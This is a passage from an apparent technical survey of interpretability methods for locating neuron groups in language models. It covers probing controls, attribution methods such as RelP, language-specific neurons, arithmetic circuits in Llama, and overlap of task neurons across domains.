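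Middle layers contained neurons that seemed dedicated to a single context. One neuron in Pythia 1B was active on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. Another responded to French, but also to French names in English text. Ablating a single context neuron raised the loss (the average penalty for poor next-token predictions) on French text by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The larger model has 43 times as many neurons, so it may have more substitutes for any one of them.

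A high F1 score doesn't prove that a neuron responds to only one thing. One neuron scored above 0.95 for scientific paper titles, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activity. The rest came from section headings, which were too rare among the randomly chosen negative examples to lower the score much.

Larger models needed fewer neurons per feature on average, but the trend varied by feature. Programming languages and facts about people became concentrated in fewer neurons as models grew, parts of speech and compound words barely changed, and some simple text features were most concentrated in the smallest models. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models sometimes split a feature into more specific ones. For example, a small model may have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting.

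Researchers now train sparse probes on features learned by sparse autoencoders as well as on neurons. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025) instead trains probes on graphs of the links between units, in models with up to 14 billion parameters. These probes predicted how well the models handle language, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of up to 0.91. However, the units appear to be coordinates of the residual stream, so this is not direct evidence about groups of neurons.

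### The best of 10,000 useless neurons

Choosing neurons by how well they predict a label can turn up one that looks predictive even when none of them carries any information about the label. A hypothetical case with 500 examples, half of them labelled "present", and 10,000 neurons that switch on and off at random shows the size of the effect. On average, a neuron agrees with the label 250 times, with a standard deviation of √(500 × ½ × ½) ≈ 11.2, or 2.2 percentage points. A neuron that is usually wrong is as useful as one that is usually right, because the probe can give it a negative weight, so the search is equivalent to about 20,000 tries. The highest of 20,000 draws from a normal distribution is typically about 4 standard deviations above the mean. The best neuron is therefore about 59% accurate on the data used to choose it, but 50% accurate on new data.

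The problem is worse for groups. If the researcher picks the best 51 of these useless neurons, reverses the ones that are usually wrong, and takes a majority vote, the result is right on about 84% of the same 500 examples but only half of new ones. Collecting more data helps a lot, since with 5,000 examples the best single neuron reaches only about 53%.

The remedy is to choose neurons on one set of examples and score them on another. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) applies the average-difference rule to learned features on 113 tasks and chooses the features using only the training data. The layer should also be chosen without using the test data. Gurnee and colleagues compared models by their best layer on the test data. The models had between 6 and 32 layers, so those with more layers had more chances at a high score. This probably matters little for features as easy to detect as a programming language.

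### Controls that make a probe result repeatable

Held-out data is a weak test if it closely resembles the training data. Suppose a researcher builds 1,000 sentences from 20 templates, such as "The capital of ___ is ___", and splits them at random. Every template will probably appear in both the training and test sets, so the probe can do well by recognising templates. Keeping all the sentences from each template in the same set removes this shortcut. Gurnee and colleagues took related precautions with facts about people. They allowed each name at most three times in a dataset, and they used only activations on surnames because first names often indicate gender.

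A probe may also be powerful enough to memorise the answers. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this with a control task that gives each word in the vocabulary a random label. If "cat" gets label 17, it keeps that label in every sentence. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe can learn them only by memorising the label for each word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. They probed the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, for parts of speech.

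| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The real-task accuracies are almost identical, but the probe with 1,000 hidden units learned the random labels nearly as well as the real ones. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may be more accurate on the first layer because the word is easier to identify there.

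One weakness of control tasks is that success on random labels doesn't come entirely from the probe, because the labels depend on word identity, which the model represents. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection after its prompt-based method reached 74.48% on random labels, even though other tests in the study suggested that the method adds little of its own.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents control tasks as the baseline for probe accuracy. Researchers now adapt the random labels to the specific shortcut they are worried about. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone.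 To control for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis did better than their controls, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one.

#### Counting the bits

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how hard a property is to learn as well as how accurately a probe predicts it. In its setup, Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both use a probe that gives the correct label a probability of p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. This is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.15 bits when p is 0.9.

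Bob also needs the probe. In the *online code*, Alice sends a small first block of labels without using any probe. Both then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With K possible labels and blocks ending at examples t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels from tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | activations)

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples and i runs from 1 to S − 1. If the property is easy to read from the activations, the probe becomes accurate early and the later blocks are cheap. A *variational code* charges for the probe's weights directly instead.

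On ELMo's word-embedding layer, a standard probe was more accurate on random labels (96.3%) than on parts of speech (93.7%), which would suggest that the layer represents the random labels better. The online code needed 302,000 bits for the random labels and 173,000 for parts of speech, and this shorter code more sensibly suggests that the layer represents parts of speech better. Across ten probe designs, accuracy on this layer favored the random labels in eight, and code length favored them in none.

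Code length was also steadier than accuracy across seeds. Voita and Titov repeated the analysis with five seeds for the probe, leaving the language model unchanged. With one seed, accuracy was higher for layer 1 than for layer 2 (97.48% to 97.31%), but with another it was higher for layer 2 (97.48% to 97.38%), so a single run could have favored either layer. The code lengths for the two layers stayed well apart.

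### Stable accuracy, unstable members

These controls test the probe's performance, but a claim about a neuron group also requires that its members stay the same. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) checked this for "H-Neurons", a small set of neurons that Gao and colleagues had linked to made-up answers in 2025. They asked Gemma 3 4B each question ten times and kept only the questions it answered correctly every time or never. They then trained logistic regression probes with an L1 penalty, which grows with the sum of the absolute weights and sets most of them to zero. The probes kept between four and ten of the 348,160 neurons.

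When two neurons carry the same information, an L1 penalty is the same whether the classifier puts a weight of 1 on either neuron or 0.5 on each, so small chance variations in the data can determine which neurons it uses. An L2 penalty is based on squared weights, so splitting the weight halves the penalty, and the classifier tends to use both neurons. Comparing classifiers trained with the two penalties therefore helps to reveal interchangeable neurons.

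| Questions | Neurons selected | Strongly correlated with an unselected neuron | Average overlap between refits on resampled data | Also top-ranked with an L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open (web questions) | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

"Strongly correlated" means a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value, and overlap is intersection over union. The selected neurons have many substitutes, and the list of "hallucination neurons" was only partly repeatable. The signal for wrong answers was repeatable. A probe trained on NQ-Open reached an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ, although the sets selected for the two datasets had no neurons in common.

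### Information that is present but not used

Like a recording of activity, a probe can pick up information that the rest of the model doesn't use. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but only an intervention can show whether the model uses it.

Gurnee and colleagues studied neurons that tracked a person's gender or occupation, or whether the person was alive. They ablated individual neurons while the model classified people on these properties from a few examples in the prompt, and found very little effect. They suggest that either the model had already computed the fact elsewhere and the neurons were merely responding to it, or other neurons could take over. Ablating neurons one at a time does not detect redundancy, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

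The hallucination neurons also predicted errors well but had little effect when removed. In MedGemma 4B, a medical version of Gemma, seven neurons predicted wrong biomedical answers with an AUROC of 0.955, but setting them to zero lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. In Gemma 3 4B, zeroing nine neurons cut accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%, while zeroing random neurons from the same layers cut it to 48.2%. Cavus and colleagues treat the effect of the nine neurons as causal and beyond chance, but their significance test compares the ablated model only with the intact one. If the neurons were a major cause of wrong answers, removing them should have raised accuracy.

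### Language-specific neurons

Language is an easier case because labels are plentiful and ablation has large effects. Researchers usually choose language neurons with a statistic computed from the labels instead of a trained probe. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) describes the standard method, language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which Tang and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each neuron, LAPE takes the share of tokens in each language on which the neuron is positive, rescales the shares to add up to 1, and computes their entropy, −Σ r log r, where r is a rescaled share. For example, a neuron that is positive on 60% of French tokens and 5% of tokens in each of six other languages scores about 1.23, while one that is equally active in all seven scores the maximum of 1.95. The method discards neurons that are not often active in any language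 and, from the rest, keeps those with the lowest scores.

*Language Arithmetics* (2025) identifies these neurons for 21 languages in Llama-3.1 and finds most of them in layers 17 to 28. Related languages share many of them. For example, Swedish and Danish share 290, about three-quarters of each language's total.

LAPE looks only at whether an activation is positive. If a neuron is always positive but far stronger in Japanese than in other languages, it gets the maximum entropy and LAPE rejects it. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no count with the full distribution of activations, including negative ones. For each pair of languages, the researchers compute the area shared by the two distributions:

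overlap(k, k′) = ∫ min[pₖ(v), pₖ′(v)] dv

The overlap is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they never coincide. For each neuron, the method then splits the languages into two clusters, choosing the split that minimizes the largest overlap between a language in one cluster and a language in the other. Suppose Chinese and Japanese overlap by 0.8, but neither overlaps with any other language by more than 0.1. Separating Chinese alone leaves an overlap of 0.8 between the clusters, while separating the pair leaves at most 0.1, so the method assigns the neuron to Chinese and Japanese together. It keeps a neuron only if the largest overlap between the two clusters is below a threshold.

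The researchers tested seven languages in Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM3-3B. To ablate a language's neurons, they set each one to its average activation in the other languages. The table shows the resulting percentage-point drop in Llama's accuracy on reading comprehension (Belebele) and school mathematics (MGSM).

| How the neurons were chosen | Belebele, target language | Belebele, other languages | MGSM, target language | MGSM, other languages |
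|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPE | 2.75 | 0.07 | 6.96 | 0.88 |
| Entropy and peak activity (Zhang and colleagues) | 1.22 | −0.02 | 4.40 | 0.30 |
| Distribution overlap | 4.94 | −0.02 | 9.44 | 0.18 |

On Wikipedia text, the new method's neurons did 4.9 times as much damage to the target language per neuron as LAPE's. This somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, because LAPE selected 4,587 neurons and the new method selected 2,972, and longer lists usually include weaker neurons. With lists of equal size, the new method's ratio of damage in the target language to damage elsewhere was 4 to 8 times LAPE's in Llama, but only 1.1 to 1.9 times that of Zhang and colleagues' method.

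Neurons assigned to a group of languages can matter more for one of those languages than the neurons assigned to it alone. Ablating the neurons assigned only to Chinese raised the loss on Chinese Wikipedia by just 0.01. Ablating the 232 neurons assigned to Chinese and Japanese together raised the loss on Chinese Wikipedia by 1.24 and on Japanese text by 0.92.

In an unusually careful random control, the researchers drew the same number of neurons from each layer and shifted each by as many standard deviations as its counterpart in the real group. Over three random draws, this raised the loss by an average of 0.013, compared with 1.198 for the real groups, so the size of the shift doesn't explain the damage. However, the main experiments select and ablate only the gate factor of each activation. When they used the full product that reaches the residual stream, the ratio of target damage to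 other damage in Llama fell from 274 to 97, though LAPE's fell proportionally more, from 23 to 4.

The ablations also give some evidence of joint effects, which the researchers don't discuss. They split the single-language neurons into those that LAPE also finds and those it misses. Ablating the two parts separately raised the loss by 0.27 and 0.30 on Wikipedia, and by 0.40 and 0.33 on a second set of texts. These add up to 0.57 and 0.73, both well below the 1.198 from ablating all the neurons at once. Some of the neurons may therefore compensate when others are missing.

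## Groups found by estimating each neuron's effect on a chosen task

The "hallucination neurons" predicted wrong answers well, but removing them barely changed the model's accuracy. Researchers can avoid this problem by selecting neurons for their effect on the output from the start. They pick a task and a number that measures the model's output on it, then estimate how much that number depends on each neuron. The neurons with the largest effects are the candidate group.

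The most direct way to measure a neuron's effect on a task is to ablate it and rerun the model. Doing this separately for every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B takes about 459,000 reruns per prompt. Attribution estimates all of these effects from a handful of runs.

### From ablation to a gradient

Let m be the output measure, for example the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" after "The parents". A neuron has activation n on this prompt, and ablation replaces it with n′, for example its activation on "The parent". The replacement lowers the measure by m(n) − m(n′). Over a small enough range any smooth function is close to a straight line, whose slope is the gradient ∂m/∂n, so

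m(n) − m(n′) ≈ (n − n′) × ∂m/∂n

The right-hand side is the neuron's attribution. A neuron with a positive attribution supports the measured answer, and one with a negative attribution works against it. This method needs less computation because backpropagation, the algorithm that also trains these networks, computes the gradient for every neuron in one backward pass. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) reports that the full calculation takes two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass.

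Suppose that later layers pass a neuron's activation n on unchanged up to 1 and cap it there, so that the measure is m = min(n, 1), and that ablation sets n to 0. If n is 0.8, the slope is 1 and the attribution is 0.8, which equals the drop in m that ablation would cause. If n is 3, m is capped at 1 and the slope is 0. The attribution is then also 0, even though ablation would lower m from 1 to 0, a failure called saturation.

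Attribution can fail badly in real models too. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used 100 pairs of prompts. The first prompt in each pair was a sentence such as "After Ben and Anna went to the park, Ben gave a ball to", where the right answer is Anna, and the second swapped the two names. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation between attributions and the effects of actually replacing the activations was 0.006. They summed the scores over all the coordinates of each output vector, so this correlation measures how accurate the estimates are for whole MLP layers, not for single neurons.

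### Integrated gradients and RelP

Integrated gradients replaces the slope at one point with the average slope along the way from n′ to n:

attribution = (n − n′) × ∫₀¹ ∂m/∂n, evaluated at n′ + α(n − n′), dα

In the capped example, the slope is 1 from 0 to 1 and 0 from 1 to 3. The average slope is 1/3, and multiplying it by the distance of 3 gives the correct attribution, 1. In practice, researchers sample a limited number of points, each of which needs its own backward pass. With ten evenly spaced points from 0.3 to 3, three lie below the cap, so the estimate is 0.9.

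RelP (relevance patching) changes the function only in the backward pass, instead of sampling it. It treats each nonlinear step as multiplying its input by a factor, which it computes for the current prompt and then holds constant. In the example, capping 3 at 1 amounts to multiplying by 1/3, so the slope is 1/3 and the attribution is again 1, this time from one pass. RelP can still be wrong. If the replacement value is 2 instead of 0, ablation leaves the measure at its cap, so the actual effect is 0, but RelP gives an attribution of 1/3.

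In a model like Llama 3, RelP freezes three things:

| Step | What the model computes | What RelP holds constant |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | the residual stream divided by its overall size | the size |
| Attention | a weighted sum of vectors from earlier positions | the weights |
| Swish | g × σ(g), where σ(g) lies between 0 and 1 | σ(g) |

The only remaining nonlinearity is the product inside each gated neuron. With σ(g) fixed at s, the activation is s × g × u, where g and u are the neuron's two readings of the residual stream. If s = 0.5, g = 2 and u = 3, the activation is 3. The slope is 1.5 with respect to g and 1 with respect to u, so g gets a credit of 1.5 × 2 = 3 and u gets 1 × 3 = 3. The credits add up to 6, twice the activation. The *half rule* corrects this by halving the gradient through every such product. Without it, a path through ten gated MLPs would get 2¹⁰ (about a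 thousand) times too much credit.

This also explains why one backward pass is enough. A linear function has the same slope everywhere, so averaging over many points would give the same answer as using one, and the half rule handles the products. Arora and colleagues, who developed the method at the same time, prove that the credit is then conserved from layer to layer. Conservation doesn't guarantee that the credit goes to the right neurons. For instance, a neuron gets no credit for changing where a later head attends, because the attention weights are fixed.

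On the GPT-2 Large test above, RelP's correlation with real replacement was 0.956.

Redundant neurons are harder for all these methods to score. Suppose m = min(n₁ + n₂, 1) and both activations are 1. Removing either neuron alone doesn't change m, and the plain gradient gives both a score of 0. Integrated gradients does too if it moves one neuron at a time. RelP would give each neuron 0.5, which is too high for removing one alone, but the two scores add up to the correct effect of removing both. RelP's scores may therefore be more useful for finding groups.

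### Faithfulness and completeness

Attributions are only a way of choosing neurons. To test the choice, researchers go back to ablation. Faithfulness is the share of the score that survives when they keep only the chosen group, often called a circuit, counting from the score with everything ablated. Completeness uses the same scale for the opposite test, in which they ablate the circuit C and keep the rest. If m(·) is the average of the output measure when only the units in brackets stay intact, then

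completeness = [m(all except C) − m(none)] / [m(all) − m(none)]

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Suppose the logit difference is 5 in the intact model, 1 with everything ablated, 4.6 with only C intact, and 1.4 with only C ablated. Faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9 and completeness is (1.4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.1. Faithfulness tests whether the group is sufficient, and completeness tests whether it is necessary. If both are high, the rest of the model can perform the task without the group.

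Arora and colleagues used faithfulness to compare attribution methods on five tasks from a public benchmark, where the units are whole attention heads and MLPs. The benchmark's score is the average distance of faithfulness from 1 across circuit sizes, so lower is better. Choosing units at random scored 0.74, two versions of integrated gradients scored 0.16 and 0.10, and RelP and a plain gradient method both scored 0.08. RelP's advantage therefore depends a good deal on the model and the units.

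### Subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues then looked for circuits made of single neurons in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. They used four sentence templates. The simplest has a subject and a verb, and the others add a second noun, as in "The secretaries near the cars", where the model should predict "have" over "has". For each template, they computed attributions on 300 pairs of sentences, with a singular subject in one sentence and a plural subject in the other. They ranked the neurons by attribution, kept the top k, set the rest to their average values, and tested the result on 40 other pairs.

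They ran the same procedure on several kinds of unit. With integrated gradients, circuits of MLP activations were already a hundred times smaller than circuits of output coordinates, but still somewhat larger than circuits of features from sparse autoencoders. RelP eliminated that remaining difference, producing the circuits of about 200 neurons. At that size, both faithfulness and completeness were near-perfect. RelP needed one backward pass, while integrated gradients used ten.

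The comparison with sparse autoencoders, if anything, favors the autoencoders. They don't reproduce a model's activations exactly, and the test let a circuit include the leftover error as a separate unit. A circuit of features can therefore look small while relying partly on error that nobody has interpreted. However, the study used existing autoencoders of one width for Llama, and better ones might need fewer features. In Gemma 2 2B, autoencoders with about 16,000 and 65,000 features gave similar results, and neurons stayed competitive with both.

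The figure of 200 may overstate the number of distinct neurons, because Arora and colleagues count a neuron at two token positions as two units. Neuron 12,056 in layer 19, for example, has a high score at three positions in the "secretaries" template. The figure also excludes attention, which the test leaves running while it removes MLP neurons. Even 200 neurons can have a great many connections. When the researchers started from the top 1,000 neurons and kept only the strongest connections between them, they needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness.

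What the neurons respond to suggests that different groups handle the noun and the verb. The important neurons at the subject and the word after it are mostly in middle layers and respond to the noun's grammatical number. Those at the last word before the verb are in very late layers and respond to the verb's grammatical number.

Most tasks don't have pairs of matched sentences, so the researchers repeated the search using only the original sentences, with zero as the replacement value. MLP activations again gave smaller circuits than output coordinates, and RelP again did better than integrated gradients.

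### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also traced a task that takes more reasoning than agreement. They gave the chat version of the same model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", where the model has to take an intermediate step, from Dallas to Texas, before getting to Austin. They used the sum of the five highest logits as their output measure and kept every neuron whose attribution was at least 0.5% of that sum, except for 12 that were active on every dataset.

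For the Dallas question, this left 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 by hand whose machine-written descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six sets: "Dallas" (2 neurons), "state" (6), "Texas" (2), "capital" (6), "say a capital" (4) and "say Austin" (3). They then steered one set at a time by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Steering five of the sets changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted their labels. For example, suppressing the two "Texas" neurons made the model name the capital of another state. Steering the "state" neurons did not change the top answer.

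One "say a capital" neuron, number 8,079 in layer 23, was influential across the dataset. Scaling its activation between 0 and 2 times the normal value could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions.

These very small groups have real causal effects, but their labels are less certain. Arora and colleagues were trying to replicate a 2025 result in which Lindsey and colleagues used learned features to find the same six categories in another model. They therefore knew which categories to look for when they chose 23 of the 257 neurons, and they don't state a role for the other 234.

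#### An older dispute about where facts are stored

In 2022, Dai and colleagues used integrated gradients to find "knowledge neurons", which they linked to individual facts such as the capital of France. The same year, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, which adds random noise to the input and then restores internal activations to see which ones recover the right answer. Both results encouraged the idea that researchers could locate a fact and edit it there. Hase and colleagues (2023) found that the locations identified by causal tracing did not predict where editing works.

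A plausible reason for this is that tracing finds the activations that carry a fact on a given prompt, while editing only has to add something to the residual stream that outweighs the old answer. Many layers can do that. The newer neuron studies described here make a narrower claim. They change activations while the model runs and observe the answer, which can show that a prediction depends on certain neurons but not that those neurons store the fact.

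### Addition as a bag of rules

Several groups have studied the neurons involved in arithmetic, which provides thousands of prompts with known answers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in Llama 3 8B and three other models. They ranked neurons by replacing each one's activation, one neuron at a time, with its value on a different problem, rather than by using gradients. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness in the 16 later layers where the answer forms. Roughly 45% of the neurons important for each operation were unique to it.

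Most of these neurons seem to follow simple rules. One in layer 24 is strongly active on subtraction problems whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a certain remainder after division. No single rule identifies 158 as the answer to 226 − 68, but each matching neuron adds a little to the logit of 158, and together they make it the top answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". An automatic procedure matched 91% of the top neurons to at least one type of rule, although it required only a 60% overlap between the prompts that activate a neuron and the prompts the rule covers.

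Ablation supports the account. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the problems that the rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and did less harm on other problems. Removing neurons at once from several types that applied to a given problem hurt accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons from types that didn't apply.

The problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, so its mistakes don't seem to come from too few rules applying. On the problems it got wrong, the matching neurons gave slightly less support to the correct answer.

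### Twenty-eight neurons that add

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) describe what looks more like an algorithm. They gave Llama-3.1-8B ordinary sums and questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as "what month is six months after August?" They found that, for this question, the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and only later turns 14 into February.

For each task, they first trained a search to find a small set of directions in the residual stream that carries a given quantity. They tested these directions by copying that part of the stream from one prompt into another and checking that the answer changed as predicted. Just before the layer-18 MLP, they could swap the month or the offset with over 95% accuracy. Just after it, accuracy for the month was about 80 percentage points lower, and swapping the directions for the answer had begun to work.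 They concluded that the addition happens in that MLP.

Copying the answer directions between tasks gave the clearest evidence for a shared mechanism. When the researchers copied them from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying them from month questions into sums made the model give the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. Even for month questions that the model got wrong, the copied number was the correct sum 63% of the time.

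Feucht and colleagues then selected layer-18 neurons by how much of their output lies in the answer directions. For each neuron, they divided the length of the part of its output weight vector that lies in those directions by the vector's full length, and kept neurons with a ratio above 0.4. This gave 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons for addition. The same rule gave 26 neurons for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays, and all but one of these neurons were among the 28 for addition.

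Setting the 28 neurons to zero cut accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while zeroing the layer's other 14,308 neurons cut it only to 86%. This is a stronger comparison than a random control of equal size, because removing 500 times as many neurons reduced accuracy far less. Most of the new errors in the second test were on sums of two large numbers, so the threshold probably excluded some relevant neurons.

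#### How the neurons share the work

The 28 neurons fall into clusters, and each cluster tracks the sum on a circle with a different period. On a circle with period T, the number N is N/T turns from the start. With a period of 10, the number 22 is 2.2 turns from the start, in the same place as 12 and 32. With a period of 20, 12 and 22 are on opposite sides. The model uses periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit base-10 numbers rather than cycles of 12 months or 7 days.

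The neurons in a cluster all write to the same small part of the residual stream, the plane of the cluster's circle. Each neuron adds a vector whose length is set by its activation. The sum of these vectors points to the answer, whose position no single neuron gives on its own.

A gated neuron multiplies two readings, a gate and a second reading, which helps to combine the two inputs. In one neuron, the gate responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the second reading responds when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of five. The neuron is strongly active when both conditions hold. About 17 of the 28 neurons split the inputs this way for hours, months and weekdays, but for plain sums all 28 use both readings for both numbers.

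The cluster with period 2 has two neurons. Their output weights are almost parallel within the answer directions, but the neurons push in opposite directions because one neuron's activation is always negative. Setting both to zero moved probability from the right answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. This suggests that the model needs circles with short periods to separate neighbouring numbers, which are less than 4 degrees apart on the circle with period 100 but opposite each other on the circle with period 2.

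These results all come from one model and from questions that require adding forwards. Feucht and colleagues did not study how later layers turn the sum 14 into February.

### Do the two accounts conflict?

The two accounts conflict less than the words "algorithm" and "heuristics" suggest. A neuron that responds when a sum has a given remainder on division by 5 is a rule in one account and part of a circle in the other. Arora and colleagues used RelP on 10,000 sums and found similar neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. For every possible last digit, at least one neuron's attribution separated the sums ending in that digit from the rest with an AUROC of 0.9 or better, counting neurons whose attribution was lower for those sums. As a check, they also looked for neurons that respond to remainders on division by each number from 2 to 9, and found clear cases only for 2 and 5, the divisors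 of 10.

The group sizes, 28 neurons and 3,200 (200 in each of 16 layers), don't conflict either. Feucht and colleagues tested whether 28 neurons are sufficient within layer 18 and left every later layer intact. Nikankin and colleagues restricted all the later layers at once, so their group also has to turn the sum into a word. They also used numbers up to 1,000 and studied each of the four operations. They see periodic features as only a partial view of a larger mechanism, which fits both sets of results.

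Researchers still disagree about how organised the neurons are as a whole. Nikankin and colleagues describe many separate rules that each push up some answers. Feucht and colleagues describe clusters whose arrows are meaningful only in combination, and which the model reuses across tasks that have little in common on the surface. The second description explains more about the step in layer 18, because it predicts what happens when a sum moves from one task to another. Nobody has shown that it extends to the later layers or to multiplication.

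*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) links a much larger number of neurons to particular digit positions in addition, about 60% of the MLP neurons in the relevant layers of Llama 3 8B. It selected neurons whose activations help to distinguish pairs of digits. As with probing, many of these neurons may carry information about the digits without much affecting the answer.

### Neurons that hinder a task

A neuron's attribution score can be negative, but many studies keep only the neurons with the highest scores. Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, studied the neurons with the highest and lowest scores. They used multiple-choice questions for four tasks: recognising names, finding phrases, judging sentiment and commonsense reasoning.

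They measured the probability of the right option relative to the other three. Using only the right answer's probability among all tokens can give a high score to a neuron that raises every option equally. To reduce the influence of lucky guesses, they shuffled the options to make three versions of each question, then added up each neuron's integrated-gradients scores across the versions. They also dropped neurons that helped on some questions and hindered on others. They used only five questions per task to choose the 100 most helpful and the 100 most harmful neurons.

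To lower accuracy, they silenced the helping neurons or doubled the activations of the hindering ones, and they did the reverse to raise it. They changed 100 neurons each time. The table gives the change as a percentage of the original accuracy, averaged over the four tasks.

| Model | Lowering: helping | Lowering: hindering | Lowering: both | Raising: helping | Raising: hindering | Raising: both |
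|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 42.1 | 44.6 | 51.4 | 14.3 | 10.8 | 16.7 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 46.0 | 28.9 | 54.2 | 19.3 | 19.3 | 22.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 22.8 | 26.0 | 33.0 | 7.9 | 3.7 | 9.2 |

The gains from silencing hindering neurons are the most informative result, because general damage to a model rarely improves its answers. Changing 100 random neurons, or the 100 most active ones, had almost no effect. Changing the neurons selected by the knowledge-neuron method lowered accuracy by an average of 12.8% in Llama 2 7B and 5.4% in Llama 2 13B.

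The "both" columns are weak evidence for Li and colleagues' conclusion that helping and hindering neurons interact. They tried a range of mixtures and reported the best one. The range appears to have included all-helping and all-hindering sets, in which case the combined result could not be worse than either alone.

They also found neurons that help with one task and hinder another, so a neuron is "good" or "bad" only for a particular task.

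## Comparing the neurons used by many different tasks

The neurons that matter for one task, such as subject-verb agreement, may matter just as much for another, such as arithmetic. To find out whether they do, researchers list the important neurons for many tasks and count how many each pair of lists has in common. They then ablate the neurons found for one task (the source) while the model performs another (the target). If two tasks depend on the same group of neurons, their lists should overlap, and ablating one task's neurons should worsen the model's performance on the other.

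In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) compared the neurons that language models use for 46 tasks. They concluded that the models divide their work much as the human brain does.

### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Neuroscientists have found brain networks that respond to particular kinds of thinking. The language network responds to sentences, the theory-of-mind network to reasoning about what other people believe or want, and the intuitive-physics network to reasoning about how objects behave. The multiple-demand network responds to mentally demanding problems such as arithmetic and logic. Han and colleagues sorted their tasks into four domains that match these networks: 8 language tasks, 20 formal reasoning tasks (including computer code), 9 physical reasoning tasks and 9 social reasoning tasks.

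Each task consists of minimal pairs, which are two versions of a problem that differ in one detail and have different right answers. In one social task, "Ali just won the competition" becomes "Ali just lost the competition", and the answer changes from "joyful" to "sad". A model gets a pair right only if it prefers the right answer for both versions, which guessing would achieve 25% of the time. The researchers included a task for a model only if that model got at least 60% of the pairs right. The six models have between 24 and 123 billion parameters and come from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families.

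They scored every MLP neuron with the plain-gradient form of attribution and kept the neurons with the highest positive scores, up to 0.1% of the model's total. This gave 1,311 neurons in the smallest model and 2,523 in the largest. They used activations after the nonlinearity, but only at the last token before the answer, so the method misses neurons that act earlier in the prompt. In the agreement circuits that Arora and colleagues found, for example, it would pick up the neurons just before the verb but miss those at the noun.

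Han and colleagues compared pairs of lists using the Jaccard index, also called intersection over union. Averaged over the six models, the overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Overlap was higher within domains in every model.

The researchers also used an algorithm to sort the tasks into four clusters based only on the overlaps. The clusters matched the four domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78. This index measures how often two groupings agree on whether to keep a pair of tasks together or apart, scaled so that chance gives 0 and identical groupings give 1. The models also ranked pairs of tasks by overlap in similar orders, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.70. Ignoring ties, this means that when one model has more overlap for one pair of tasks than for another, a second model has the same ordering about 85% of the time. This comparison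 doesn't require matching individual neurons between models.

### How much overlap chance would give

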